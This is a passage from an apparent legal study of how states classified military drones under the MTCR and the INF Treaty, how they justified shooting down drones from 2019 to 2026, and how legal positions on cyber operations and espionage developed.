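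On 24 July 2020 the United States acted unilaterally. State Department spokesperson Ortagus (2020) announced in *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy* that the government would "invoke its national discretion" and treat selected Category I drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) lists the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk among the drones that stood to benefit. The change did not apply to cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles or advanced combat drones.

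Ford insisted that this was an interpretation of the guidelines, not a departure from them. A presumption, he argued, can by definition be overcome. Courts presume that defendants are innocent but still convict some of them. The guidelines also leave each export to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. Other partners had come to treat the presumption as a ban, which Ford called a category mistake.

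Ford was right that the text stops short of a ban. But a court overcomes the presumption of innocence one defendant at a time, on evidence about that defendant, whereas the United States overcame the presumption of denial in advance for every drone under a certain speed. Ford answered that officials would still review each sale on its merits and would not presume approval. That may be so, but a presumption only sets the starting point of a review, and the United States had changed that starting point.

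The failed proposal also counts against him. American diplomats spent more than two years asking for an amendment, which is odd if the guidelines already allowed the new policy. One can reply that an amendment would have given all the partners the same rule, which a national policy could not do. But lawyers interpreting a treaty would still treat the episode as a sign that the other parties did not share the American reading.

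### The 2025 decision

The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy, and in January 2025 it allowed more flexibility over Category I exports generally, though still not for factories. The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones "similar to how it reviews requests to export manned fighter aircraft". Officials would consider each sale under the general American policy on conventional arms, which counts non-proliferation as one factor. The 2020 policy had applied only to slower drones, but Karako described the new one as applying to all drones.

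He also drew a larger conclusion from it: "And you know what? They are aircraft." The State Department's narrower wording describes how officials will process an application, and a government can review two things in a similar way without classifying them as the same thing. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, also quotes the department as saying that the MTCR "remains an important component" of national security policy. The United States did not leave the regime or ask to take drones off the list.

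The most immediate effect was on Saudi Arabia, which had asked for more than 100 MQ-9s that spring. Stone and Catchpole (2025), in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, reported for Reuters that the change allowed this sale to go ahead and would help buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and countries in Eastern Europe. The change did not itself complete the sale, and the missile category was never the only obstacle to exports. Washington had withheld large drones from Ukraine because it feared that enemies would capture the technology. The category had not stopped every sale in the Gulf either, since the United States approved eight MQ-9Bs for Qatar in March 2025, six months before the change.

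### The case for and against

Supporters of the American policy mainly cite competition. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Unmanned Aerial Systems Exports* (2020) complained that outdated standards gave "an unfair advantage" to countries outside the MTCR. Dent and Rumley (2025), in *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, note that Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq, all American partners, bought Chinese drones. Saudi and Chinese firms also set up a joint venture to build drones in the kingdom. Supporters argue that if buyers will get drones anyway, they should get them from a supplier that attaches conditions. Dent and Rumley wanted the change to come with updated non-proliferation standards and stronger safeguards.

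Recent figures suggest that the United States has not been shut out of the market. Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia*, reports data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in which the United States was the largest exporter of military drones over the past few years, and it and Iran together supplied 86 per cent of exports. But the data cover military drones in general and the war in Ukraine dominates them, so they are weak evidence about sales of Reapers to the Gulf. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said in 2020 that buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones, to which the Category I restrictions had never applied, and the data are consistent with this.

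Supporters also argue that the MTCR was never meant to cover slow drones. Faster vehicles are better at delivering nuclear weapons. Two RAND reports, from 2014 and 2018, played down the risk that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles. Others worry that slow drones could spread chemical and biological agents. The Congressional Research Service treats the policy's effect on proliferation as an open question.

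Critics fear the precedent more than any particular sale. The MTCR depends on voluntary restraint, so if its leading member interprets the guidelines to suit its own industry, other exporters can do the same. In February 2018, Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that relaxing the controls on drones could legitimise relaxing them later on conventionally armed missiles, which armies were also using more and more.

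Part of that prediction has already come true, at least in the debate. Some supporters of separating drones from missiles now argue for treating missiles more like drones. Karako's commentary on the 2025 decision, CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, calls the change "welcome, overdue, and wholly insufficient" and attacks the presumption against exporting missiles as a relic of the Cold War. In the CSIS discussion he said that missiles, like drones, "just aren't that special", and spoke favourably of a bill in Congress that would abolish the presumption of denial.

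### Protest, imitation and silence

Several governments objected in 2020, some before the decision. Russia's foreign ministry said in June that the plan would deal a severe blow to the regime, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder, *Russia says US plans to lift curbs on drone sales would hurt* (2020). In early August, after the announcement, the ministry said it wanted to preserve the MTCR's "purely technical nature", according to TASS's *Control of missile technologies must remain technical*. Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reported that close allies had explicitly asked Washington not to make the change, and quoted Stohl on "great and widespread opposition" among them.

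These objections show that the partners did not agree with the American reading in 2020, but they were complaints about policy. The Russian ministry spoke of damage to an arrangement, and the allies made requests. The guidelines are not legally binding, so there was no legal breach to protest.

The reaction to the 2025 decision is harder to establish. Neither Kuramitsu nor Stone and Catchpole mention an objection from a partner government, and Stone and Catchpole report that allies in Europe and the Pacific were interested in buying. This is weak evidence of acceptance, because both accounts date from the first weeks after the decision, MTCR partners do much of their business in private, and a reaction may have gone unreported in English. An ally that objected in 2020 may also have seen no point in objecting again.

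In 2020 R. Clarke Cooper, a State Department official, encouraged China and other MTCR members to follow American review procedures for drones, Airforce Technology reported. Australia, a US partner, has a strong interest in American technology, and the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, has examined what regulatory changes Australia might need to benefit from the American reforms. Such work helps Australia prepare to adapt to American policy, but it does not amount to adopting the view that drones are aircraft for the purposes of export control.

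States come closest to a common pattern in their controls on smaller drones. In August 2026 the US Commerce Department raised the flight time at which its national security controls apply from 30 minutes to three hours, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). China announced revised controls in October, also with a three-hour threshold, according to Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026). China's commerce ministry presented the measures as consistent with common international practice and its non-proliferation commitments. These two large producers now use a similar threshold, but neither has presented it as a position on whether a large drone is a missile.

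### The INF Treaty: a category as a counter-charge

Russia and the United States had already disputed the same classification under a binding treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both countries from having ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and the ban applied to those that delivered weapons.

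In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it and made its own accusations, including that American armed drones breached the treaty. Russia's argument about drones is plausible on a literal reading, because a Reaper is an unmanned, self-propelled, winged vehicle that takes off from the ground, carries weapons and has a range well above 500 kilometres.

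The United States answered that a missile makes a one-way trip, while a drone returns, lands and flies again, and that the 1987 INF Treaty did not restrict reusable aircraft. The treaty's purpose, which counts in interpreting it under article 31 of the Vienna Convention, gives that answer some support. The negotiators wanted to eliminate a class of missile, and the treaty's definition of a cruise missile makes much less sense if it also covers aircraft that operate like bombers. But the definition did not include the words "one-way", so the United States had to read them into it.

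Russia's conduct suggests that it did not take the charge very seriously. It was developing large armed drones in those years, which its reading of the treaty would also have banned. After the treaty ended in 2019, Vladimir Putin declared that Russia would not deploy the formerly banned missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. A Reaper was at an air base in Estonia in July 2020. If Russia had counted Reapers as such missiles, it could have used this one to justify ending its restraint. It ended its restraint only in August 2025 and, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, cited American progress towards deploying ground-launched missiles. No court or joint body ever ruled on whether the treaty banned armed drones, and the question was still unresolved when the treaty ended.

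### What would turn the American claim into a shared category

The United States has taken positions on drones through the proper officials, but in the MTCR it has not made a claim about law. In 2020 it invoked its discretion under a political arrangement, and in 2025 it changed how it reviews export applications. Neither act is subsequent practice under article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, because the MTCR is not a treaty, and neither shows a belief that international law requires or permits anything.

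The other 34 partners could react, since Washington had lobbied them for years and announced each step publicly. Ford also promised that the United States would keep notifying partners of Category I exports in advance. Some partners objected in 2020. If they have since gone quiet, their silence might mean they now tolerate the American reading of the guidelines. That silence could not by itself reclassify the drone in law, because acquiescence requires a definite legal claim and nobody has made one.

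The clearest way to create a shared category would be to amend the guidelines by consensus, which the United States proposed in 2018 but had not achieved by July 2020. Without an amendment, the American reading would gain weight if other partners began to license large drones as aircraft and gave the same reason. It would gain more if the United States accepted the reading when it was inconvenient, for example by treating a Chinese sale of large drones as an ordinary aircraft sale. So far, American officials have used the new category for American exports.

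Even a consensus of that kind would settle only what 35 governments mean by a political promise. To remove drones from the missile category in international law, states would have to write the distinction between drones and missiles into a binding instrument, or assert it as law in a dispute where another state's rights were at stake. The argument over the INF Treaty came closest to such a dispute. The United States was already insisting then that a drone is an aircraft, while still officially treating the same drone as a Category I system under the MTCR.

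## Drones shot down or off course, 2019 to 2026: what states claimed

Air law forbids military drones to enter another country's airspace without permission, but it does not settle what that country may do to a drone that enters anyway, or what the owner may do after losing one. The answers depend on the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against one another (article 2(4)) but preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" (article 51). In its Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ held that only "the most grave forms" of force are armed attacks, so a state can suffer unlawful force and still have no right to use force in return. The United States disagrees and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force.

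Shooting down a drone kills nobody on board, and a drone that strays over a border may have nobody steering it. The UN Charter's drafters didn't have either case in mind, so governments have had to decide how to describe each incident as it arose.

### Iran and the United States, June 2019

On 20 June 2019 an Iranian missile destroyed an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The drone, a naval version of the Global Hawk, was unarmed. It cost $220 million, according to Helal's *The Global Hawk Incident* (2019). U.S. Central Command (2019) called the downing "an unprovoked attack on a U.S. surveillance asset in international airspace". A week later the United States sent the Security Council a letter with a map of the flight path (United Nations, *Letter, 27 June 2019, from the United States*, 2019).

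Iran set out its legal case on the day it shot down the drone, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative* (2019). Its ambassador wrote that the drone had flown with its identification equipment off, on "a clear spying operation", and had entered Iranian airspace despite repeated radio warnings. The ambassador claimed that Iran's air defences had acted "under Article 51" of the UN Charter and that the United States had violated Article 2(4).

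This was a bigger claim than Iran needed. As the law professors Ingber and Haque point out in Just Security's *Iran's Shifting Views on Self-Defense and 'Intraterritorial' Force* (2019), Iran never described the flight as an armed attack, which is the only thing that triggers article 51. In *Oil Platforms*, an earlier case against the United States, Iran had told the ICJ that "armed attack" must be read more narrowly than "use of force", and that a state need not invoke self-defence to keep foreign aircraft out. Ingber and Haque suspect that Iran also wrote the letter to accuse the United States before the Security Council. In a later letter, Iran's Mission to the United Nations again described the downing as "measured and proportionate military action in self-defence".

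President Trump called off planned strikes on three Iranian sites after a general told him that 150 people would die. Trump thought this was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone" (DW, *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll*, 2019). "We had nobody in the drone," he told reporters (RFE/RL, *Trump Appears To Downplay Drone Strike, Says 'Hard To Believe' Was Intentional*, 2019). According to a White House transcript, he also praised Iran for not shooting down a plane with 38 people aboard that he said had been in its sights. The United States reportedly responded with cyberattacks on Iranian intelligence agencies and missile-control computers.

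Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, wrote in Just Security that Trump had the legal test wrong. Proportionality in self-defence limits a state to the force it needs to stop the attack, which may be more or less than the attacker used. Trump was explaining a policy choice rather than stating a view of the law, so his restraint is not evidence of opinio juris.

The United States made its considered legal claim six months later, after it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Iraq on 2 January 2020. In a letter to the Security Council dated 8 January, circulated by the United Nations (2020), it listed the downing of the drone among a series of Iranian "armed attacks". The claim was convenient for the United States, which was using it to justify a killing it had already carried out. A legal critique in Just Security rejected the label on the ground that downing an unmanned aircraft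 was not one of the gravest forms of force.

### The Black Sea, March 2023

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators brought it down in the water. American officials called the interception reckless, unprofessional and a violation of international law, and summoned the Russian ambassador. Russia's defence ministry denied any contact and said the drone had flown with its transponder off into a zone Russia had declared restricted for its war in Ukraine.

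In its statements, the United States did not call the loss an armed attack, although a deliberate collision would have been one under the doctrine behind the 2020 letter. American commanders said they did not know whether the pilot had meant to hit the drone, which made the question easier to avoid. The United States did preserve its position on the restricted zone by promising to keep flying wherever international law allowed.

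### Poland and Romania, 2025 and 2026

Early on 10 September 2025, Russian drones crossed into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Vohs (2025), in *Russia's Drone Incursion into Poland*, counts at least 19, which matches the figure Prime Minister Donald Tusk gave parliament that day. Just Security's *Legally Available Options in Response to Russia's Penetrations of NATO Airspace* (2025) counts more than 24 over seven hours and dates the incursion to 11 September, although Poland had already consulted its NATO allies about it by then. Allied fighters shot down up to four drones, the first time NATO aircraft had engaged such threats in allied airspace. A missile fired at one of the drones hit a civilian building near Lublin.

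In a letter requesting an emergency session of the Security Council, Poland called the incursion an "attack" and said there was "no doubt that this was not accidental". Forty countries signed a statement rejecting what they called a violation of the UN Charter, a phrase that could mean a breach of the ban on force or only of Polish sovereignty. Russia's explanations ranged from denial to mistake. Poland invoked article 4 of the NATO treaty, under which members consult when one feels threatened, rather than article 5, which treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all.

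Nine days later three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and allied jets escorted them out without firing.

Romania had suffered many more incursions than Poland, and its government used milder words. Three days after the Polish incident, two Romanian F-16s followed a Russian drone for nearly an hour until it left Romanian airspace. *Law 73 of 2025* gave Romanian forces a domestic legal basis for shooting down unauthorised aerial vehicles under specific conditions (Coca-Constantinescu 2026, *Romania dispatch*). The law shows that Romania thinks it may destroy such vehicles, but not whether it would regard doing so as self-defence or airspace policing.

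On 29 May 2026 a drone carrying explosives hit an apartment building in Galați, a Romanian port on the Danube, and injured a woman and a 14-year-old boy. It was one of 232 drones Russia launched at Ukraine that night. Romanian radar tracked it, but the defence ministry said there was "no opportunity" to intercept it. President Nicușor Dan identified it as a Russian Geran-2 and suggested that Ukrainian air defences had knocked it off course. Vladimir Putin said it might have been Ukrainian.

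Romania's foreign ministry called the strike a serious violation of international law, and Romania held Russia fully responsible. It expelled the Russian consul in Constanța and closed the consulate. But its military described the strike as "a conflict at our border, with consequences for the local population", not as an attack on the country. According to Just Security's *Drones Over Europe*, no state accused Russia of breaching the ban on the use of force. NATO condemned Russian recklessness but did not hold Article 4 consultations.

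NATO consulted over the Russian drones in Poland, which are not known to have injured anyone, but not over those in Romania, where one put two people in hospital. The amount of harm does not explain the difference. Poland, unlike Romania, said that Russia had sent the drones on purpose.

### An aircraft with nobody aboard

If the Global Hawk was over international waters, Iran used force unlawfully by destroying it. Destroying another state's property can be a use of force even if nobody is hurt. Scholars doubted, however, that the downing was an armed attack. In *Oil Platforms* the ICJ declined to rule out that mining a single military vessel might justify self-defence, and lawyers often treat that remark as setting the minimum for an armed attack. Schmitt placed the loss of the drone well below that minimum because no lives were at risk. Mining a warship endangers its crew even if everyone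 survives. Deeks and Anderson (2019), in *Iran Shoots Down a U.S. Drone*, thought the lack of risk to life weighed against an American claim of self-defence, and knew of no earlier case on the point.

One can object that article 51 does not mention casualties and that a Global Hawk costs more than many crewed aircraft. Under the American doctrine, any illegal use of force is enough to trigger the right of self-defence, so it does not matter whether anyone was on board. But few states accept that doctrine, and the United States did not launch missiles in response to its drone losses in 2019 or 2023. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, had reportedly warned Iran that a single American death would bring a military response, which tied the threat to loss of life rather than to any illegal use of force.

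European governments acted similarly. After the September incursions, Tusk said that Poland would shoot down intruding aircraft, and he made no exception for those with pilots. But NATO destroyed drones over Poland and escorted fighters out of Estonia. The European Policy Centre's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* (2025) justifies the difference by arguing that Poland could not know whether the drones were armed and so could treat them all as an armed attack. But the same uncertainty applies to a fighter jet, and the 2025 article in Just Security treats the high-performance fighters over Estonia as the clearest use of force among the incidents. A better explanation for the difference is that the fighters had pilots, who can answer a signal and turn round, and killing one could start a war.

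The law distinguishes between drones and crewed aircraft when a state fires within its own airspace. The crew of an intruding plane have a right to life under human rights law, and a state policing its airspace may use lethal force only to protect life. A drone carries no crew, so the state may destroy it more readily. Earlier practice supports this distinction. Japan approved a plan in 2013 to shoot down foreign drones that ignored warnings, after concluding that the cameras on Chinese drones could detect the warnings. India shot down a drone, reportedly Pakistani, in 2019. Deeks and Anderson also cite Israel, but some of its targets belonged to Hamas, an armed group that Israel was fighting at the time, so those cases are poor precedents for peacetime relations between states.

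Lawyers disagree about why this practice is lawful. The simplest explanation is that a state may police its own airspace. Ingber thinks a state that shoots down a surveillance drone over its own territory does not breach article 2(4) of the UN Charter, because it is not using force against another state's territory or independence. Haque suggests the shootdown falls within a state's domestic affairs, which the Charter does not regulate.

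Helal doubts the policing argument. He thinks the law on the use of force applies instead when an incursion shows hostile intent, and that the tension between Iran and the United States in 2019 met that test. Under that law, Iran could fire only in response to an armed attack, and one unarmed drone probably did not amount to one. But he notes that, under the US Navy's legal handbook, even an unarmed intelligence aircraft in foreign airspace may pose enough of a threat to justify self-defence. This US position supports Iran's argument.

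### One-way drones

The Geran-2 is the Russian version of the Iranian Shahed-136. It flies to a target and explodes on it, which makes it a loitering munition, or "kamikaze drone". Under the one-way test that the United States applied in the INF dispute, the Geran-2 is a missile. It also has wings and an engine, and it crosses borders slowly enough for a fighter to follow it.

Vohs treats military drones as a special type of military aircraft. She considers the presence of a drone with a warhead over foreign territory at least a threat of force, and that of an unarmed drone only a violation of sovereignty. The 2025 article in Just Security calls the Geran-2 a loitering munition but assesses it under the rules on intruding military aircraft. The label hardly matters under the law of neutrality, since an expert manual on air warfare bars a warring state's aircraft, drones and missiles from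 neutral airspace and requires the neutral state to use the means it has to stop the violation.

Whether a drone is labelled an aircraft or a munition matters more for the steps before firing. States normally intercept an aircraft by identifying it, warning it and escorting it away or making it land. These steps don't work on a machine with no pilot and perhaps no radio link. A missile heading for a town is already an attack, so nobody would expect a warning. If a Geran-2 is a munition, a state may reasonably treat its arrival as the start of an attack, whereas a single military aircraft that crosses the border usually only violates sovereignty.

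The European responses do not settle whether a one-way drone is legally an aircraft or a munition. Romanian pilots shadowed one for nearly an hour, as they might have shadowed a plane, while Poland shot drones down as a "direct threat". Tactical concerns, including the risk of debris falling on people below, could explain both responses. Russia also sent Gerbera decoys, some of which carry no warhead, and a pilot can hardly apply a different legal category to each drone on a radar screen. None of these governments has publicly said which category applies.

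### Force that nobody intended

If the Galați drone was heading for Ukraine, Russia meant to use force, but not against Romania. Whether that breaches article 2(4) depends on whether the article requires intent to use force against the state that was hit. The Articles on State Responsibility, the International Law Commission's text on when states are responsible for wrongful acts, do not generally require intent. Whether it is required depends on the rule that was allegedly broken.

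The 2026 analysis in Just Security applies the rules of treaty interpretation to Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and leans towards requiring intent, but concludes that the law is unclear. The article prohibits force "against" a state in "international relations", and both terms suggest something that one state directs at another. In *Oil Platforms* the ICJ asked whether Iran had aimed a missile and mines at American ships in particular, although it was discussing armed attacks, not the wider category of force. The Charter's drafters were responding to the deliberate wars of the 1930s and 1940s. State practice is inconsistent. When a Ukrainian air defence missile came down in Poland in 2022, NATO's secretary-general said that it was "not Ukraine's fault" and blamed Russia for the war.

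Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues instead that a use of force requires no intent. The state must have caused the harm, and his test for causation includes whether a reasonable state would have foreseen it. He accepts that most scholars who have considered the question require intent, but identifies three things they can mean by it. On the narrowest version, a state must mean to hit the target it hits. On the version he finds most common, which he calls hostile intent, it must mean to use force against the state it hits. On the broadest, it need only mean to use force against someone.

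| Event | Intent to hit that target | Intent to use force against that state | Intent to use force at all | Buchan's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An armed drone hits the wrong building in the state it was sent against | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach if foreseeable |
| An armed drone sent against one state comes down in another | No breach | No breach | Breach | Breach if foreseeable |
| A surveillance drone crashes and injures people | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach if foreseeable |
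| A weapon fires because of a malfunction | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach if foreseeable |

The Galați strike belongs in the second row, so even some of those who require intent would find a breach.

Buchan's main historical example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which happened during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia because of an outdated map. Supporters of an intent requirement stress that China complained of violations of sovereignty and diplomatic law but did not cite the ban on force in article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Buchan replies that China called the bombing an attack and a blatant breach of international law "whether deliberate or not", while Russia and Iraq said that it violated the Charter. He infers that they had article 2(4) in mind. That is plausible, but none of them named the article, and governments choose such words carefully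 when they want to preserve a legal claim. Iran was more explicit after the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. It told the ICJ that even a genuine mistake would not have made the act lawful.

Both sides also rely on the same sentence about cyber operations, in which Australia says it assesses force by considering an operation's "intended or reasonably expected" consequences. According to Just Security, the phrase may hint that a state must at least have been reckless or negligent. Buchan thinks it concerns causation, because the test is what a reasonable state would have foreseen, not whether this state took enough care. The word "or" counts against a strict requirement of intent, but it is consistent with both Buchan's test and a negligence test, which would usually lead to the same result.

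Buchan argues on practical grounds that requiring intent would leave gaps, particularly for AI. His examples include a defensive cyber system that malfunctions and attacks computers in another country, and a warship's automated defences that mistake one state's aircraft for another's. The victim would have to prove what a government intended, even though the system's developers may be unable to explain what it did.

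Just Security raises the concern that a test based on foreseeability could cover too much. Russia knows that Ukrainian jamming sometimes sends its drones towards Romania. If foreseeability were enough, Russia might be using force against its neighbours each time it launched a barrage, and Ukraine might be doing the same when Russian jamming turned its drones towards the Baltic states. The same problem arises with the Ukrainian naval drone that exploded in the port of Constanța a week after the Galați strike, since Ukraine admitted the drone was its own and blamed Russian jamming. One answer is that the other side's interference breaks the chain of causation, but this is less convincing when the interference is routine and the launching state has planned around it.

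Romania's silence about the ban on force does not resolve the argument. Russia denied that the drone was Russian and never claimed that stray drones are lawful, so Romania had no legal claim to answer. Romania also had good reason to avoid a word that might bring NATO closer to war.

Whether a mistaken drone entry counts as a use of force matters less than one might expect. The entry still violates sovereignty, and the state responsible owes reparation for the damage. The exception for events beyond a state's control does not cover events caused by its own neglect. The victim may also respond to any breach of its rights with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps short of force. The label "force" matters most to a state that shares the American view that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, because that state could then claim self-defence over an accident.

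An automated defence system may also misclassify a harmless aircraft as an attacker and fire at it. A strict reading of article 51 allows self-defence only against an actual armed attack, so even an honest error is unlawful. A more lenient reading excuses an honest and reasonable mistake. But perhaps no person believed an attack was under way when the system fired, so the question becomes whether the state acted reasonably beforehand in testing the system, securing it against tampering and choosing where to deploy it. No court has ruled on such a case.

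### Where governments now agree

No government in these incidents argued that a drone may enter foreign airspace because nobody is on board. The United States said that its Global Hawk had stayed outside Iranian airspace. Russia denied sending drones across borders or said that they had gone astray. Both governments argued about the facts and did not challenge the rule that a military drone needs permission to enter, which is good evidence that they accept it.

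States also largely accept that a state may shoot down a drone that intrudes into its airspace, after a warning if feasible. In 2019 the United States objected that Iran had fired at a drone in international airspace, but did not dispute Iran's right to defend its own airspace. Russia's position on the drones destroyed over Poland is weaker evidence, because Russia could hardly protest their loss while denying that it had sent them.

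Governments have not agreed on why a state may shoot down a drone, and the reason determines what else the state may do. A state policing its airspace can destroy a drone that has crossed the border, but has no basis for striking the launch site. A state acting in self-defence might also strike the launch site, if that was necessary to stop an attack. Iran has claimed this wider right in its letters to the UN, though in June 2019 it only shot down a drone that it said was in its airspace.

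## Cyber operations, 1999 to 2026: from silence to published legal positions

In cyber operations, states use computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage targets elsewhere. For many years, states carried out many of these operations but gave very little legal explanation for them. Intrusions are harder to detect and trace than drones, which show up on radar when they cross a border and leave wreckage if shot down. An intruder may stay in a government network for months before anyone notices, and the victim may never prove which state was responsible. Governments that do find out often keep quiet, because a complaint would reveal what they can detect and might limit what their own hackers may do.

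No treaty specifies whether breaking into a foreign computer should be treated like reading someone's letters, crossing their border or bombing them, and different rules apply to each. Over the past decade, governments have begun to publish legal positions on cyber operations. More than 100 states now have one, either their own or shared with their region.

### Estonia, Stuxnet and the early silence

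In 1999 the general counsel's office of the US Defense Department issued *An Assessment of International Legal Issues in Information Operations*. The office thought other states might well come to regard an unauthorised computer intrusion as a violation of the victim's sovereignty, and perhaps as "equivalent to a physical trespass". It said the victim could at least expel the intruder and secure its system against a return. Governments hardly mentioned the law for the next decade.

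In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. For about three weeks after that, floods of junk traffic knocked the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers offline. Estonian ministers blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Estonia did not ask its NATO allies to treat the cyberattacks as an armed attack, and its defence minister said that NATO did not yet define cyberattacks as military action. The attacks did no permanent damage and Estonia could not prove who had ordered them, so its decision not to ask is poor evidence of its view of the law.

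Security researchers found the Stuxnet computer worm in 2010, after it had made uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin until they failed. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which officially acknowledged it. If an aircraft had bombed the centrifuges, hardly anyone would have doubted that this was a use of force. But Iran's president admitted only limited damage, and Iran did not go to the Security Council to claim that it had suffered an armed attack. In 2019, by contrast, Iran cited the right of self-defence in article 51 of the UN Charter on the day it shot down an American drone.

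Neither Iran, the target, nor the states suspected of carrying out Stuxnet made a legal claim about it. Other governments therefore had no claim to answer, and their silence is not evidence that they thought the operation lawful.

### The Tallinn Manuals

In 2008 several NATO members founded a research centre in Tallinn, the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE). It asked Schmitt, the scholar who criticised Trump's reasoning about the Global Hawk, to lead a group of experts in setting out the rules for cyber operations. The first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) dealt mainly with force and war. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) added the rules for peacetime, when most cyber operations take place. The experts worked in a personal capacity, and the manuals are not legally binding.

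The Tallinn Manual restates existing international law for cyber operations. It treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. Scale and effects also determine whether it is an armed attack. The Manual's experts could not agree whether Stuxnet had been an armed attack.

The Tallinn Manual says that a state must not violate another state's sovereignty through cyber operations short of force, but its experts disagreed about how much harm that takes. Some thought that planting malware, deleting data or making a system temporarily unavailable was enough. The manual therefore leaves open whether flooding websites with traffic, as happened in Estonia in 2007, violates sovereignty by itself.

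Some American lawyers thought the manual presented disputed claims as settled law. Huang Zhixiong, a law professor at Wuhan University, thought its threshold for a use of force was too low. Other critics complained that it missed operations that disrupt without causing physical damage.

Private experts cannot create state practice, but they can prompt governments to form a view. Ingber's *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* (2017) credits the Tallinn process with pushing states to consider the rules and keep developing them. A government lawyer who rejects the Tallinn Manual's rule on sovereignty soon has to explain what the law is instead.

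### What victims and suspects said

Dan Efrony, formerly the Israeli military's chief lawyer, and Yuval Shany, a law professor in Jerusalem, tested whether states were using the manual. Their article *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* appeared in the American Journal of International Law in 2018. They drew on two American think tanks' public lists of cyber incidents and studied eleven operations from the years after the first manual. For each, they looked at what the victim and the suspected state said, and whether anyone relied on the rules.

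One of their cases was a campaign that flooded American banks with internet traffic from September 2012 into 2013. American officials suspected Iran, which denied it. The United States asked other countries for help and in March 2016 published criminal charges against seven Iranians, one of whom it also accused of breaking into the control system of a small dam in New York State. A prosecutor said that these were "no ordinary crimes" and linked the accused to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The head of the FBI promised that naming those responsible would change behaviour. Both officials spoke in terms of criminal law and deterrence, and neither said whether Iran had broken a rule of international law.

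American statements about other operations were similar. After hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures in 2014, President Obama blamed North Korea and called the attack "cyber vandalism". When he retaliated in 2016 for Russian interference in the presidential election, he accused Russia of violating "established international norms of behavior", a phrase that could refer to law or only to good conduct. North Korea and Russia both denied responsibility.

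Efrony and Shany concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules. States also differed in how much legal certainty they wanted, and some seemed content to keep the law vague. Efrony and Shany thought this might change as governments found they needed to respond to attacks together, because a joint response requires some agreement on what the attacker did wrong.

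The study's sample of eleven prominent incidents is small and covers only what became public. Government lawyers may have consulted the manual in private, but secret advice does not help custom form. The denials are also weaker evidence of custom than they look. A state that denies sending a drone over a border at least confirms a known rule on airspace, but when Iran denies attacking a bank, it is unclear which rule of international law the denial would confirm.

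Kubo Mačák, a law lecturer at Exeter, replied in *On the shelf but close at hand* that cyberspace has too little regulation but is still governed. He thought non-state projects such as the manual were essential while states hesitated.

### Espionage and the meaning of muted protest

The argument about silence is sharpest over espionage. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* concludes that spying by computer in peacetime does not in itself violate international law, though the method used may. Schmitt has supported this view by pointing to how little victims protest, and American reactions are good examples. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers it believed to be Chinese had copied the personnel records of more than 20 million people. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said that one had to salute the Chinese for it and that the United States would have done the same given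 the chance. The United States imposed sanctions over a Russian intrusion into federal agencies through SolarWinds software, but it did not call the intrusion itself a breach of international law.

Critics reply, as the Leiden essay on silence does, that most espionage stays secret, so other states have nothing to react to. The spying state also does not claim a right to spy. Some victims have protested in legal terms. After leaks in 2013 showed that American agencies had intercepted her communications, President Dilma Rousseff of Brazil told the UN General Assembly that the interception breached international law. The UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript from the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security, records Brazil's delegate as saying that the lack of a formal protest "cannot be interpreted as acquiescence".

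The claim that silence does not mean consent goes too far as a statement of law, since silence can amount to acquiescence under the conditions the ICJ has set. But announcing it in advance is a useful precaution, because it makes a state much harder to count among those that accept a practice.

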